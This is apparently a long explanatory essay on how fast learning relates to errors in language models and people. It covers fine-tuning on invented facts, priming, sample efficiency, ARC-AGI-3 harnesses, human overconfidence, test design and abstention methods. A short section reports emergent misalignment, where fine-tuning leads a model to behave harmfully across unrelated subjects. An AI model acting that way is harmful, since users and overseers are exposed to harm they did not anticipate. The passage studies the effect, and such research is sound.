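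They also used HaluEval, in which the model must pick the invented answer from a pair. The table shows how each result changed after training on the invented authors, with Brier scores multiplied by 100.

| Measure | Standard training | FINCH |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA accuracy | −13.9 | −2.6 |
| HaluEval accuracy | −9.8 | +3.3 |
| Brier score (a rise is worse) | +14.7 | +9.1 |

FINCH prevented most of the loss of accuracy on TruthfulQA but less than half of the rise in the Brier score. The Brier score depends on both accuracy and confidence, and a rough calculation can separate the two. If the model had stated 90% confidence for every answer before and after training, each answer that changed from right to wrong would have raised its score by 0.8. The fall in accuracy would then account for about 11 points of the 14.7-point rise under standard training, but only about 2 points of the 9.1-point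 rise with FINCH. On that assumption, most of the remaining rise with FINCH comes from confidence that matches accuracy less well, which a check of accuracy alone would miss.

Some other methods kept the Brier score lower, but they did so because the model learned less. One method, which ignores the most surprising words in the training data, raised the score by only 1.9 points but left accuracy on the new task at 53.8%, almost exactly what it had been before training.

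### How one new fact spreads

A new fact can also appear in answers to unrelated questions. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), Sun, Aksitov and colleagues call this priming, after the psychological effect in which exposure to one thing influences the response to a related one. One of their training texts said that joy is most often associated with the colour vermilion. After training on this text, a model completed a sentence about the colour of polluted water by suggesting that it could be vermilion.

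The researchers used 1,320 short texts, ranging from true statements through exaggerations and falsehoods to scrambled words. Each contained one of 12 keywords, which were colours, places, jobs or foods. They trained models from three families (PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama) on one text at a time, mixed in with other training data. They then measured how the probability of the keyword had changed in unrelated sentences on the same theme:

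priming score = average of (keyword's probability after training ÷ its probability before)

Because the score is a ratio, a high score doesn't always mean frequent errors. A keyword whose probability rises from one in a million to one in 10,000 has a score of 100 but will still rarely appear. However, Sun and colleagues confirmed that models produce a keyword more often as its probability rises.

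In one experiment the text appeared once every 20 batches of eight examples, and the pattern was already clear after three appearances among several hundred examples. Priming was much weaker in sentences on other themes, so a text about vermilion affected answers about colours far more than answers about jobs.

The best predictor of priming was how surprising the keyword was before training. Priming usually followed if the model had given the keyword a probability below about one in 1,000 in the new text, and there was very little above that level. This held for all three model families and for two sizes of PaLM 2. When the researchers put the text in the prompt instead of training on it, the link between surprise and priming was much weaker.

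A surprising text requires a bigger change in the model's predictions, but that may not explain the spread. In PaLM 2, priming increased together with memorisation of the text during the first five training steps. In Llama and Gemma it didn't, so a model can learn a new fact without spreading it to the same extent. Sun and colleagues say they don't know what causes priming.

The researchers found two ways to reduce this priming. One is to rewrite the text with "stepping stones", intermediate ideas that make the keyword less surprising. Suppose a keyword has a probability of one in 10,000. If the rewritten text first introduces a related idea with a probability of one in 100, and the keyword then has a probability of one in 100, neither step falls below the threshold. They tried this on the 48 texts that had caused some of the strongest priming. It cut the priming score by a median of 75%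 in PaLM 2 and about 50% in the other two models, and the models still learned the original text. Other kinds of rewriting helped less, which supports the idea that surprise itself contributes to the spread.

The other method leaves the text unchanged and discards the largest 8% of the changes to the weights. In PaLM 2, this lowered the priming score by a median of 96%, while the model still remembered the text and predicted Wikipedia articles as well as before. This is odd because the largest changes are usually the most useful. When the researchers kept only the largest 15%, the model still remembered the text, but the priming remained too. The smaller changes are apparently enough to reproduce the text, but cause less priming.

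Both methods reduce errors without requiring more exposures to the new fact. They also suggest checking the new data before fine-tuning for words to which the model assigns a very low probability. This check takes little compute.

### Emergent misalignment

Priming stays mostly within a theme, whereas emergent misalignment spreads harmful behaviour across subjects. When fine-tuning causes emergent misalignment, the model can behave harmfully without any harmful examples in the prompt.

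In 2026 experiments, changing the learning schedule did not clearly improve alignment at similar training loss. If fast training were the cause of the problem, a gentler schedule should reduce it. The models need to be compared at similar loss because a slowly trained model can look safer just because it has learned less from the harmful examples.

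## Comparing machines with human learners

People usually need far fewer examples than machines do, and they make characteristic errors when they learn from only a few. But they take longer to learn. Educating a person takes about two decades, while training a large language model takes months. If learning in less time made learners careless, people should be more careful than machines, but that comparison leaves out how many examples each needs.

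### How much data each learner uses

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that people are vastly more sample-efficient than language models. Someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million by adulthood. Patel estimates that the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and he calls the difference close to a millionfold. That figure is near the top of his range. At the lower end, 10 trillion tokens would be 50,000 times the human total, and a person awake for 16 hours a day would need more than 800,000 years to take in that many words.

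Patel adds that the gap persists after a model's initial training. A student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, while in a common method of reinforcement learning the model attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times. He writes that at least hundreds of human experts produce example solutions and marking schemes for each skill.

How much more data machines need than people depends on what counts as human training data. Patel notes that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. But by then the teenager has also spent about 90,000 waking hours watching things move and judging distances. Counting those hours makes the human total more than 4,000 times larger. Even with those hours included, Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving cars.

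Language raises the same problem, because children hear words while also seeing, touching and moving. Patel estimates that this sensory experience amounts to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which could reduce the gap to a hundredfold or less. Measured in bits, children may even receive more data than language models. Using recordings from guinea pigs, Koch and colleagues estimated in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006) that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. Over 12 years of childhood, that comes to about 2,000 trillion bits. A training text of 40 trillion tokens holds about 160 trillion bits, assuming four bits per token.

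Patel replies that blind or deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading also take in far fewer than 200 million words. This is good evidence that the volume of sensory data doesn't explain human learning. It is weaker evidence that experience outside language doesn't matter, because blind and deaf people still learn by touching things and moving around.

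### Evolution, replay and in-context learning

Some critics of such comparisons argue that evolution has already done much of the training for people. Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. Its roughly 3 billion letters fit into less than a gigabyte, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely supplied a good learning method and good learning goals, while the equivalent of setting the weights happens during a person's life.

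But a strong prior doesn't need much storage. In the spam-filter example, one short assumption cut 4.3 billion possible rules to ten. A genome could similarly lead a brain to expect objects to persist and events to have causes, without storing particular facts.

Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much people rely on such expectations in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. Players finished a simple platform game in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised the visual cues that identify objects such as ladders, keys and monsters, players needed more than 20 minutes. Removing most of these cues had little effect on a program that learned a similar game from scratch, because it had never used them. Much of people's speed in a new game therefore comes from what they already know or expect, though the experiment can't show how much of that they inherited and how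 much they learned as children.

Patel also argues that evolution can't explain why a model still needs so much data for each new skill after its initial training. An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. In-context learning is the best counterexample, since a language model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once. But this learning doesn't outlast the prompt, and the Brown study showed that it depends on earlier training. Patel's argument is therefore stronger for lasting skills than for adapting within a session.

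People may also get more from each experience by replaying it in their heads, as machines do with stored records. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program that Wang and colleagues described in 2024, retrains on stored records and uses a learned model of each game to plan ahead. After about two hours of play per game, it beat the human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games. It did badly on several games that require long exploration, scoring 100 points in Private Eye against a human score of about 70,000. Extra computation can therefore replace experience in some narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that this works for everything a person learns.

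### Whether larger models would close the gap

The human brain has perhaps 100 trillion synapses, and Patel puts the leading models at roughly 5 trillion weights. Larger models learn more from each example, so size might account for the difference. Patel tests this idea with a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

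N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. E is the loss that no model can remove. Adding weights shrinks the middle term but leaves the last one unchanged, so a shortage of data would still limit an infinitely large model.

For a given amount of computation, the loss is lowest when α × A ÷ N^α equals β × B ÷ D^β. Starting from that point, an infinitely large model could reach the same loss with less text, by a factor of

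(1 + β ÷ α)^(1 ÷ β)

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, which gives a factor of about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that size alone can't make up for a gap of thousands or millions.

The calculation has two limits. Many models train on more text than is optimal for their size, which makes the middle term large relative to the last. If it were three times as large, an infinitely large model could reduce the text needed by a factor of about 140. The formula also assumes a fixed training method, and Kim and colleagues estimated that a better one could reduce the text needed fivefold. The argument shows that making models larger is not enough, but it doesn't establish how much text better methods could save.

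### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

Lifetime totals are hard to compare because people and machines learn such different things. Giving both the same unfamiliar task is a more direct comparison. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of 135 small puzzle games that does this. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, gets no instructions, and has to work out both the rules and the goal.

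The score depends on how many actions the player takes to complete each level:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The score for each level is the square of the human baseline number of actions divided by the system's number, which makes moderate inefficiency look like a large gap. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%, though in practice the test stops a system after five times the median human number of actions. A cap limits the credit a system can get for beating the baseline.

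Ten people tried each game, and the foundation used a game only if at least two of them completed it. So the claim that people can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who finished it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of people finished. The forum commenter momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, objects that this method guarantees a high human score and hides performance above the human level. The first objection is fair for the headline comparison. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* has since provided more detailed data on how 458 participants did.

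When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best of four leading AI models scored 0.50%. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects a model to a task) and 99.9% with another. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

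The harness mattered more than how much the model reasoned. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to none, but 62.7% with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol used the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, both on that harness.

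ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. If Astra had done that on 96% of all levels, its total score would be far above 62.7%, so the 96% figure probably comes from the Provider Adapter run, unless it covers only the levels Astra finished.

These results weaken the claim that a trained model always needs more experience than a person to master something new. They don't contradict Patel's lifetime totals, because the benchmark doesn't count training data or reasoning between actions. A model may consider thousands of possibilities before each move without losing points. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) also cautions that people and models can follow similar paths through a task without forming the same ideas about it.

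The benchmark also can't show whether learning in fewer actions leads to more errors. A wrong move usually adds at least one extra action, so a player who makes many mistakes gets a low efficiency score by definition.

### Errors people make when they learn fast

In experiments, people's confidence has grown faster than their accuracy. In *Overconfidence Among Beginners* (2018), Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning asked participants to imagine a world overrun by zombies and to diagnose 60 patients from symptoms that were only partly reliable guides to two zombie diseases. For each patient, participants made a diagnosis, stated how confident they were in it, and then learned the right answer.

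The beginners weren't overconfident at first. They expected to be right about 50% of the time and were right about 55% of the time. After a few patients their confidence rose sharply, and they soon estimated their accuracy at 73% when it was still below 60%. Sanchez and Dunning attributed this to theories that participants had formed about the symptoms from very few cases. Further cases challenged those theories, and confidence levelled off for a while as accuracy slowly improved. Participants were still becoming more accurate while their confidence surged, so confident errors rose but errors overall did not.

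Experts also trust small samples too much. In *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1971) asked 84 people at meetings of psychologists to imagine that an experiment on 20 subjects had produced a statistically significant result, with a z-score of 2.23. (A z-score measures how far a result lies from the average expected by chance.) The respondents then estimated the chance that ten more subjects, analyzed separately, would give a significant result by a more lenient test that requires a z-score of 1.645.

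The 84 respondents gave a median answer of 85%, but the true chance is about 48%. Only nine answered between 40% and 60%. The expected z-score is proportional to the square root of the number of subjects, so if the effect is as large as it first appeared, ten subjects would give an average of 2.23 ÷ √2, or 1.58, which is just below the threshold.

Kahneman and Tversky described two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, and asked students which would have more days in a year when over 60% of the babies were boys. The smaller hospital would, with about 55 such days to the larger one's 25, because small samples vary more. Of 95 students, 53 said the two would be about the same and only 21 chose the smaller hospital. People who overlook how much small samples vary will see a pattern in a few examples and expect it to continue.

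Children's grammar is a milder case. Marcus, Pinker and colleagues (1992), in *Overregularization in Language Acquisition*, studied errors such as "goed" and "breaked", in which a child adds the regular ending to an irregular verb. They analysed 11,521 past-tense forms of irregular verbs in the recorded speech of 83 children. The median error rate was 2.5%, and children kept making these errors at a low rate from age two into the school years.

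Children typically began making these errors after a period of using irregular verbs correctly, at about the time they started reliably marking the past tense of regular verbs. Marcus and colleagues explain that children remember irregular forms but sometimes fail to recall one in time, and then use the rule for regular verbs instead. The more often parents used an irregular form, the less often their child got it wrong.

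Children occasionally say "breaked" because they overgeneralise the past-tense rule, but the same rule lets them form the past tense of any regular verb after hearing the verb only once. Maratsos (2000) objected that children may get individual verbs wrong much more often than the average error rate, especially rare verbs, which contribute few examples to the total.

### The feedback–truth gap

Schonfeld and Wisnia (2026), in *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback—truth gap*, propose one explanation for errors in both people and machines. They argue that a learner inevitably favours feedback over truth when it absorbs feedback faster than it can evaluate the structure of the task. They report that the resulting gap lasts in ordinary neural networks but soon closes in people.

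The machine experiments included 2,700 training runs on 30 datasets. A third of the runs used clean labels for comparison. For the rest, the researchers added label noise by randomly changing some of the training labels. A network's gap was its accuracy on the training labels minus its accuracy on separate, correctly labelled examples. At 40% noise, ordinary networks memorised many false labels and still had a gap, but its size depended heavily on the training method.

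| Method, at 40% label noise | Datasets with a measurable gap | Median accuracy on correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 73% | 65% |
| Adjusting the loss for expected label errors | 57% | 71% |
| Network with a restricted, sparse layer | 30% | 77% |
| Two networks choosing reliable examples for each other | 23% | 81% |

Schonfeld and Wisnia reanalysed an experiment in which 292 people aged 8 to 30 repeatedly chose between two options. One option was better, and the two occasionally switched roles without warning. Here the gap was the share of choices that earned a reward minus the share that were correct. The gap grew after each switch and closed within 15 to 20 trials according to the main text, or 5 to 10 according to a figure caption.

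These two gaps measure different things, and the human one is largely accuracy under another name. *Expecting the unexpected*, a review of such experiments, states that the better option paid 75% of the time and the other never paid. The share of rewarded choices is then 0.75 times the share of correct ones, so

gap = −0.25 × share of correct choices

Suppose a participant chooses correctly 90% of the time before a switch, which gives a gap of −22.5 percentage points. Just after the switch, the same habits are correct only 10% of the time and the gap is −2.5 points. The gap has risen by 20 points before the participant has learned anything from the new feedback. Someone who ignored all feedback and stuck with the old option would keep that gap until the next switch. The measure therefore can't show that people trust feedback too much, and its return to the earlier level means only that they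 found the better option again.

Schonfeld and Wisnia state that the worse option gave a reward 25% of the time. If so, the gap would still rise whenever accuracy fell, but feedback would be misleading on 25% of trials whatever people chose. They report a misleading feedback rate of 17.1%, which fits the review's version if participants chose correctly about 68% of the time.

A third experiment used brain recordings from 25 people. "Truth" here meant each person's own expectation of being right, so the gap is between the feedback and that expectation.

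Their mathematical argument has a different problem. It describes a learner with a fast channel that tracks feedback and a slow one that tracks the truth. After the world changes by an amount Δ, the gap at time t is

gap = Δ × (e^(−slow rate × t) − e^(−fast rate × t))

Each exponential is the share of the change that a channel has yet to make up. With rates of 0.1 and 0.3, the slow channel still has 61% of the change to make up after five steps, and the fast one has 22%. The 39-point gap is positive because the fast channel is closer to the truth.

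Noise makes fast learning risky, but the formula has no term for it. If 20% of feedback were false, a channel tracking a state of 1 would end up fluctuating around an average of 0.8. The model also gives the slow channel the true state at every step, information that no real learner has. The proof therefore shows that fast and slow channels separate after a change, but it doesn't show that fast learning leads to error.

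The contrast between harmful gaps in networks and useful ones in people is doubtful too. Schonfeld and Wisnia write that participants with larger gaps recovered faster. But their main measure of recovery, the number of trials it took, had a correlation of +0.20 with the gap, so people with larger gaps tended to take slightly longer.

Networks can memorise false labels, and people adapt when rewards change, but the tasks could account for this difference. The networks trained repeatedly on the same false labels, while the people got new evidence on every trial. To compare them fairly, researchers would have to give both the same stream of feedback.

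### Comparing confident errors on matched tasks

In *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, Cash and colleagues (2025) asked people and language models to estimate their own performance on the same tasks, such as answering trivia questions and recognising sketches. Both tended to be overconfident. After a task, people's estimates usually became more accurate, but the models' often did not.

That comparison covers confidence before and after a task, not how confidence changes as a learner sees more examples. Sanchez and Dunning tracked that change in people, and Zhang and colleagues did so in language models given more examples in the prompt. Their results look similar, but they used different tasks and measures of confidence. No matched experiment seems to have tested whether people or machines make more confident errors after the same few examples. Such an experiment should also record which cases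 each gets wrong, though *Mistakes as Epistemic Signatures* warns that measuring how often their errors coincide can still miss differences in how those errors arose.

### Error rate and error count

A machine can have a lower error rate than a person and still make many more mistakes if it makes far more decisions. Suppose a clerk decides 100 insurance claims a day and gets 2% wrong, while a program decides 100,000 and gets 1% wrong. The clerk makes two mistakes a day and the program makes 1,000. To make only two a day, the program would need an error rate of 0.002%.

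The figure that matters depends on what the program replaces. If it takes over the work of 1,000 clerks, mistakes fall from 2,000 a day to 1,000. If it makes decisions that nobody made before, all 1,000 mistakes are new. Patel points out that developers can afford very inefficient training because they spread its cost over billions of sessions. Any error the model learned in training can also recur across those sessions.

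Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If 1,000 clerks each have an independent 2% chance of misjudging an unusual claim, about 20 of them will get it wrong. If a model has learned the wrong rule for that kind of claim, every copy may get it wrong. A second opinion therefore helps less. Two independent clerks would both be wrong 0.04% of the time, but a second copy of the model, given the same input and settings, will usually repeat the first one's answer. However, a repeated mistake is easier to notice than scattered ones, and correcting the model once can fix it in every copy.

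## Testing a faster setting and limiting its errors

Every copy of a model can repeat the same error, so errors are worth looking for before release. Results from other systems are weak evidence of whether a faster setting will add errors. Training the same system at the faster and slower settings and comparing the error rates is a more reliable test.

### Setting up a fair comparison

The test has five steps:

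1. Fix the task, the test cases and the number of training examples.
2. Change one source of speed, such as the learning rate, the prior or the update-to-data ratio.
3. Retune the other settings separately for the fast and the slow learner, giving both the same number of attempts.
4. Repeat the training with several random seeds.
5. Record early error, lasting error, confident errors, errors on shifted cases and loss of old skills.

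The test should use as many examples as the system will have in use, because the setting that makes fewer errors with one number of examples can make more with another. Changing two sources of speed at once would make it unclear which one caused any difference.

Retuning matters because the best values of the other settings often depend on the one that changed. Developers of new optimisers had claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten rivals, all tuned with equal care, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at the largest size the speedup was only about 1.1 times. Adjusting the learning rate alone in one widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast, so a rival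 could appear to double the speed just because nobody had tuned the baseline.

Giving both learners identical settings isn't fair either. The optimiser Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW needed about 0.1. The number of combinations of settings tried also affects the result. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) reports results from the AlgoPerf competition in which some optimisers overtook others only when more combinations could be tried.

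Wen and colleagues also warn against comparing optimisers before their runs end. The loss curves of two optimisers can cross several times as the learning rate falls late in training, so the one that is ahead at an early check may not finish ahead.

A claim that one method is faster should state what it saves and what level of performance both methods reached. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) gives the formula

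speedup = resource the baseline needs to reach the target ÷ resource the new method needs

Speedup can be measured in examples, training steps, computation or time. Suppose a slow learner needs 5,000 examples to reach 10% error and a fast one needs 3,000, for a speedup of 1.67. If retuning lets the slow learner reach the same error with 3,300, the speedup is only 1.1.

A random seed sets the random parts of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Suppose the rate of confident errors varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The difference between one fast run and one slow run then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a 2-point gap could easily be due to chance. Six runs of each learner would detect a true 2-point gap more than 80% of the time.

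Each of the five measures needs its own data:

- For early error, count the mistakes on each new example before the learner trains on it.
- For lasting error, use new cases of the familiar kind once performance has levelled off.
- For confident errors, choose a confidence level in advance, such as 90%, and count the wrong answers at or above it as a share of all answers. Their share of the wrong answers alone can rise even while their number falls.
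- For shifted cases, collect examples that differ from the training data in the ways expected in use.
- For old skills, retest questions from before the new training, including some that the learner only just got right.

### How many test cases

Confident errors are rare, so it takes many test cases to detect an increase. Suppose the slow learner makes confident errors on 2% of cases and the tester wants to know if the fast one makes them on 4%. The tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal, and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it is real.

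The usual approximation for two separate sets of cases is

cases per learner = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For 2% and 4% this gives

7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.0004 = 1,137

| Difference to detect | Cases per learner, 80% power | Cases per learner, 90% power |
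|---|---|---|
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 | 1,520 |
| 2% and 3% | 3,820 | 5,110 |
| 7% and 9% | 2,880 | 3,860 |

With only 200 cases per learner, the test would miss a doubling of the error rate from 2% to 4% about four times out of five, so finding no significant difference would be very weak evidence that the faster setting is safe.

Testing both learners on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed. If the fast learner repeats half of the slow learner's confident errors, about 780 shared cases are enough, provided the analysis compares the learners case by case. The cases must also be independent, because ten nearly identical photographs give much less information than ten unrelated ones.

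Adding test cases only measures the same trained models more precisely, so it doesn't make up for too few seeds. Checking five measures also creates more chances for a false alarm. If the measures were independent and neither learner was better on any of them, there would be a 23% chance that at least one showed a significant difference at the 5% level. The tester should therefore decide in advance which measure matters most.

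### Reading a mixed result

The figures below are invented. A wildlife charity is training a model to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras and compares a fast setting with a slow one. We assume the test was large enough to establish the differences.

| Measure | Slow setting | Fast setting |
|---|---|---|
| Early error, over the first 1,000 photographs | 30% | 18% |
| Lasting error | 9% | 7% |
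| Confident errors, as a share of all answers | 2% | 4% |
| Error on photographs from new sites | 16% | 21% |
| Loss of accuracy on species it already knew | 1 point | 1 point |

The fast setting does better on early and lasting error, worse on confident errors and new sites, and equally well on old skills. Averaging the five rows would not show which setting the charity should choose, because it may care about some of them far more than others.

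If volunteers check every photograph from familiar sites, the fast setting is better. They would correct 180 mistakes instead of 300 in the first 1,000 photographs, and 700 instead of 900 in every 10,000 after that.

The choice is harder if answers with at least 90% confidence go straight into the charity's records and volunteers check only the rest. Among 10,000 photographs, the slow setting then produces 200 false records and 700 mistakes for volunteers to correct, while the fast setting produces 400 false records and 300 mistakes to correct. Because the fast setting adds 200 false records and saves 400 corrections, it is worthwhile only if a false record does less than twice as much harm as a mistake that a volunteer corrects. A false sighting of a rare species could easily exceed that limit.

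Photographs from new sites can also change which setting has the lower error rate. If half the photographs come from new sites, the overall error rate is 12.5% with the slow setting and 14% with the fast one. The two rates are equal when about 29% of the photographs come from new sites.

### A fast store and a slow store

A user who needs the speed may still be able to prevent some of the errors. Shrinking steps, resets, normalisation, loss-adaptive rates and self-distillation do this by changing how a learner trains. Another approach is to let the learner take in new information immediately but limit how soon that information changes older knowledge or leads to action.

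McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that mammals' brains work this way. On their account, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores new experiences quickly, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly and holds general knowledge. The hippocampus later replays its memories to the neocortex, mixed in with other experiences, and each replay slightly changes the connections there.

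Part of the evidence comes from people with damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas, who often lose recent memories but keep old ones. In some severe cases, the loss reaches back 15 years or more. In two experiments, rats whose hippocampus was damaged within a day of an experience performed as if the experience had never happened, while rats with later damage remembered much more.

McClelland and colleagues showed why a single store might not be enough by training a network on facts about eight plants and animals, then teaching it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but not fly. When they presented only the penguin facts, the network learned them quickly but began to classify other animals, and to some extent even plants, as able to swim and unable to fly. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old ones, the network learned them more slowly but kept nearly all of its earlier learning.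 The learning rate was the same both times, so the errors came from training on the new facts alone.

Storing each fact separately would also prevent this damage, but a network that stored robins and sparrows separately couldn't apply what it learned about one to the other. With two stores, the slow one can share knowledge between similar things while the fast one keeps new experiences separate.

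Later versions of the theory allow the slow store to learn some things quickly. *Integration of new information in memory* (McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen, 2020) discusses an experiment by Tse and colleagues in which rats spent weeks learning where to find six flavours of food. The rats then learned two new locations in a single session, and still remembered them after losing the hippocampus about two days later. In an unfamiliar arena, even healthy rats learned slowly again. In the paper's simulations, neural networks also quickly learned the parts of a new fact that fitted existing knowledge, without any replay. The parts that required a new distinction still needed gradual training that mixed new and old items. If a new item resembled only one group of old ones, replaying that group was enough.

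Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016), in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, add that replay may favour important events over common ones. For example, an animal that has met a lion at a watering hole once shouldn't need to meet it again to learn to stay away. But if a designer weights replay this way, a learner that replays a rare event too often may come to expect it in situations where it is unlikely.

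The two-store design delays the spread of new knowledge and requires storage and extra training. *ARROW* (2026) notes that systems which learn a model of their environment often keep millions of records for replay, which strains memory. The design fails if the learner loses the fast store before replaying it. It also fails if the fast store contains false records, because replay repeatedly trains the slow store on the same mistakes.

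### Fast prompts and slow weights

Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, tried a related division in language models, mainly Qwen3-8B. The prompt served as the fast part and the model's weights as the slow part. Training alternated between two phases:

1. A second language model read the first one's attempts and errors and suggested better prompts.
2. The first model practised with several of these prompts for six rounds of reinforcement learning, which changed its weights.

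This method needed a third as many weight-training steps as reinforcement learning alone to reach the same accuracy in predicting the output of computer code and in checking facts that require several sources. In mathematics, it needed about 70% as many. These figures exclude the computation used to find better prompts.

The new method also changed the model less: at the same level of performance, the trained model's probabilities differed from the original's by up to 70% less than after ordinary training. This didn't clearly prevent errors elsewhere, because the two methods had similar accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. The advantage was clearer when the researchers trained the models on mathematics and then on a second task, fact-checking. After ordinary training in mathematics, the model's accuracy on fact-checking fell to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there for the rest of the 400-step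 run. A model whose prompts and weights were trained together learned fact-checking almost as well as one with no earlier training.

However, much of the new skill could remain in the prompt. On the fact-checking task, the trained weights reached 21.2% accuracy with the evolved prompt but 11.6% with the original one. In mathematics, almost all of the gain was in the weights. A user who plans to drop the prompt later should therefore test the model without it. The method also tests the two-store theory only partly, because it doesn't replay the contents of the prompt into the weights. When Tiwari and colleagues tried a simple way to transfer them, performance levelled off below that of the combined method.

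### Knows what it knows

A learner can also learn at full speed but decline to answer until the evidence settles the question. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) formalizes this as the KWIK standard. For each case, the learner must either give an answer within a chosen distance of the truth or say "I don't know". It sees the correct answer, or a noisy observation of it, only after saying "I don't know". A run fails if any answer falls outside the allowed distance. The learner must keep the probability of failure below a chosen level and say "I don't know" no more than a limited number of times.

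One of the paper's examples shows why this can help a learner that chooses its own experiences. A traveller repeatedly picks one of three routes, and each road's cost depends on three unknown prices. An ordinary learner tries the route with the fewest roads, pays 13, and finds a set of prices that fits. Those prices put the other two routes at 14 each, so the learner never tries them, even though one really costs 12. A KWIK learner would notice that its data can't determine one of the prices on that route, try the route, and discover the lower cost. The ordinary learner gets stuck with a worse option because it treats a guess as knowledge, whereas the hot stove effect has the same result through bad luck.

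A KWIK learner avoids mistakes but may abstain a huge number of times. In the factory example, with 1,024 possible cut-offs, the halving algorithm makes at most ten mistakes. A KWIK learner answers only when all the remaining cut-offs agree, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". If the true cut-off is 1,024 and parts arrive with scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on, each label rules out just one cut-off, so the learner abstains 1,023 times. The order of the parts matters a great deal. With a cut-off of 700 and 1,000 parts in random order, the learner would abstain only about a dozen times.

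The gap is larger for some kinds of rule. Suppose an alarm sounds only when a particular combination of conditions, drawn from a list of 40, holds. A learner that may guess makes at most 41 mistakes in finding the combination, while a KWIK learner may need roughly a million abstentions. Noise also increases the number of abstentions. To estimate a coin's chance of heads to within 5 percentage points, with a 95% chance of success, the method in the paper abstains 738 times. Halving the margin quadruples that number.

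KWIK also assumes that the true rule is on the learner's list and that the labels are not systematically wrong. In the factory example, the inspector's false label would leave only cut-offs of 512 or lower. All of these classify a part with a score of 600 as bad, so the learner would give that answer instead of abstaining, and it would be wrong. Li and colleagues left open how to adapt the method when the true rule is not on the list.

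Many uses don't require a learner to avoid every mistake. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as the extreme case in which the penalty for a mistake is infinite and the penalty for abstaining is finite. If the penalty for a mistake is also finite, the learner can answer whenever the expected penalty from answering is lower than the penalty for abstaining.

### Answering above a confidence threshold

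Selective prediction applies that idea to any model that outputs a confidence score. The model answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person or a slower system. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If an error is ten times as bad as an abstention, the model should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 10%, so the threshold should be 90%.

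*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores such a system with

utility = ((1 − threshold) × right answers − threshold × wrong answers) ÷ all cases

This is the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues discuss, multiplied by a constant. A model that never answers scores zero. At a threshold of 90%, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its answers are right.

The hypothetical learner in the discussion of calibration fails this test. After a change that sped up its training, it gave 80 of 100 answers with 95% confidence, and 68 of those 80 were right. With a threshold of 90%, its coverage is 80%, its selective risk is 15%, and its utility is (0.1 × 68 − 0.9 × 12) ÷ 100, or −0.04, which is worse than never answering. Before the change, its accuracy was lower, but none of its answers passed the threshold, so its utility was zero.

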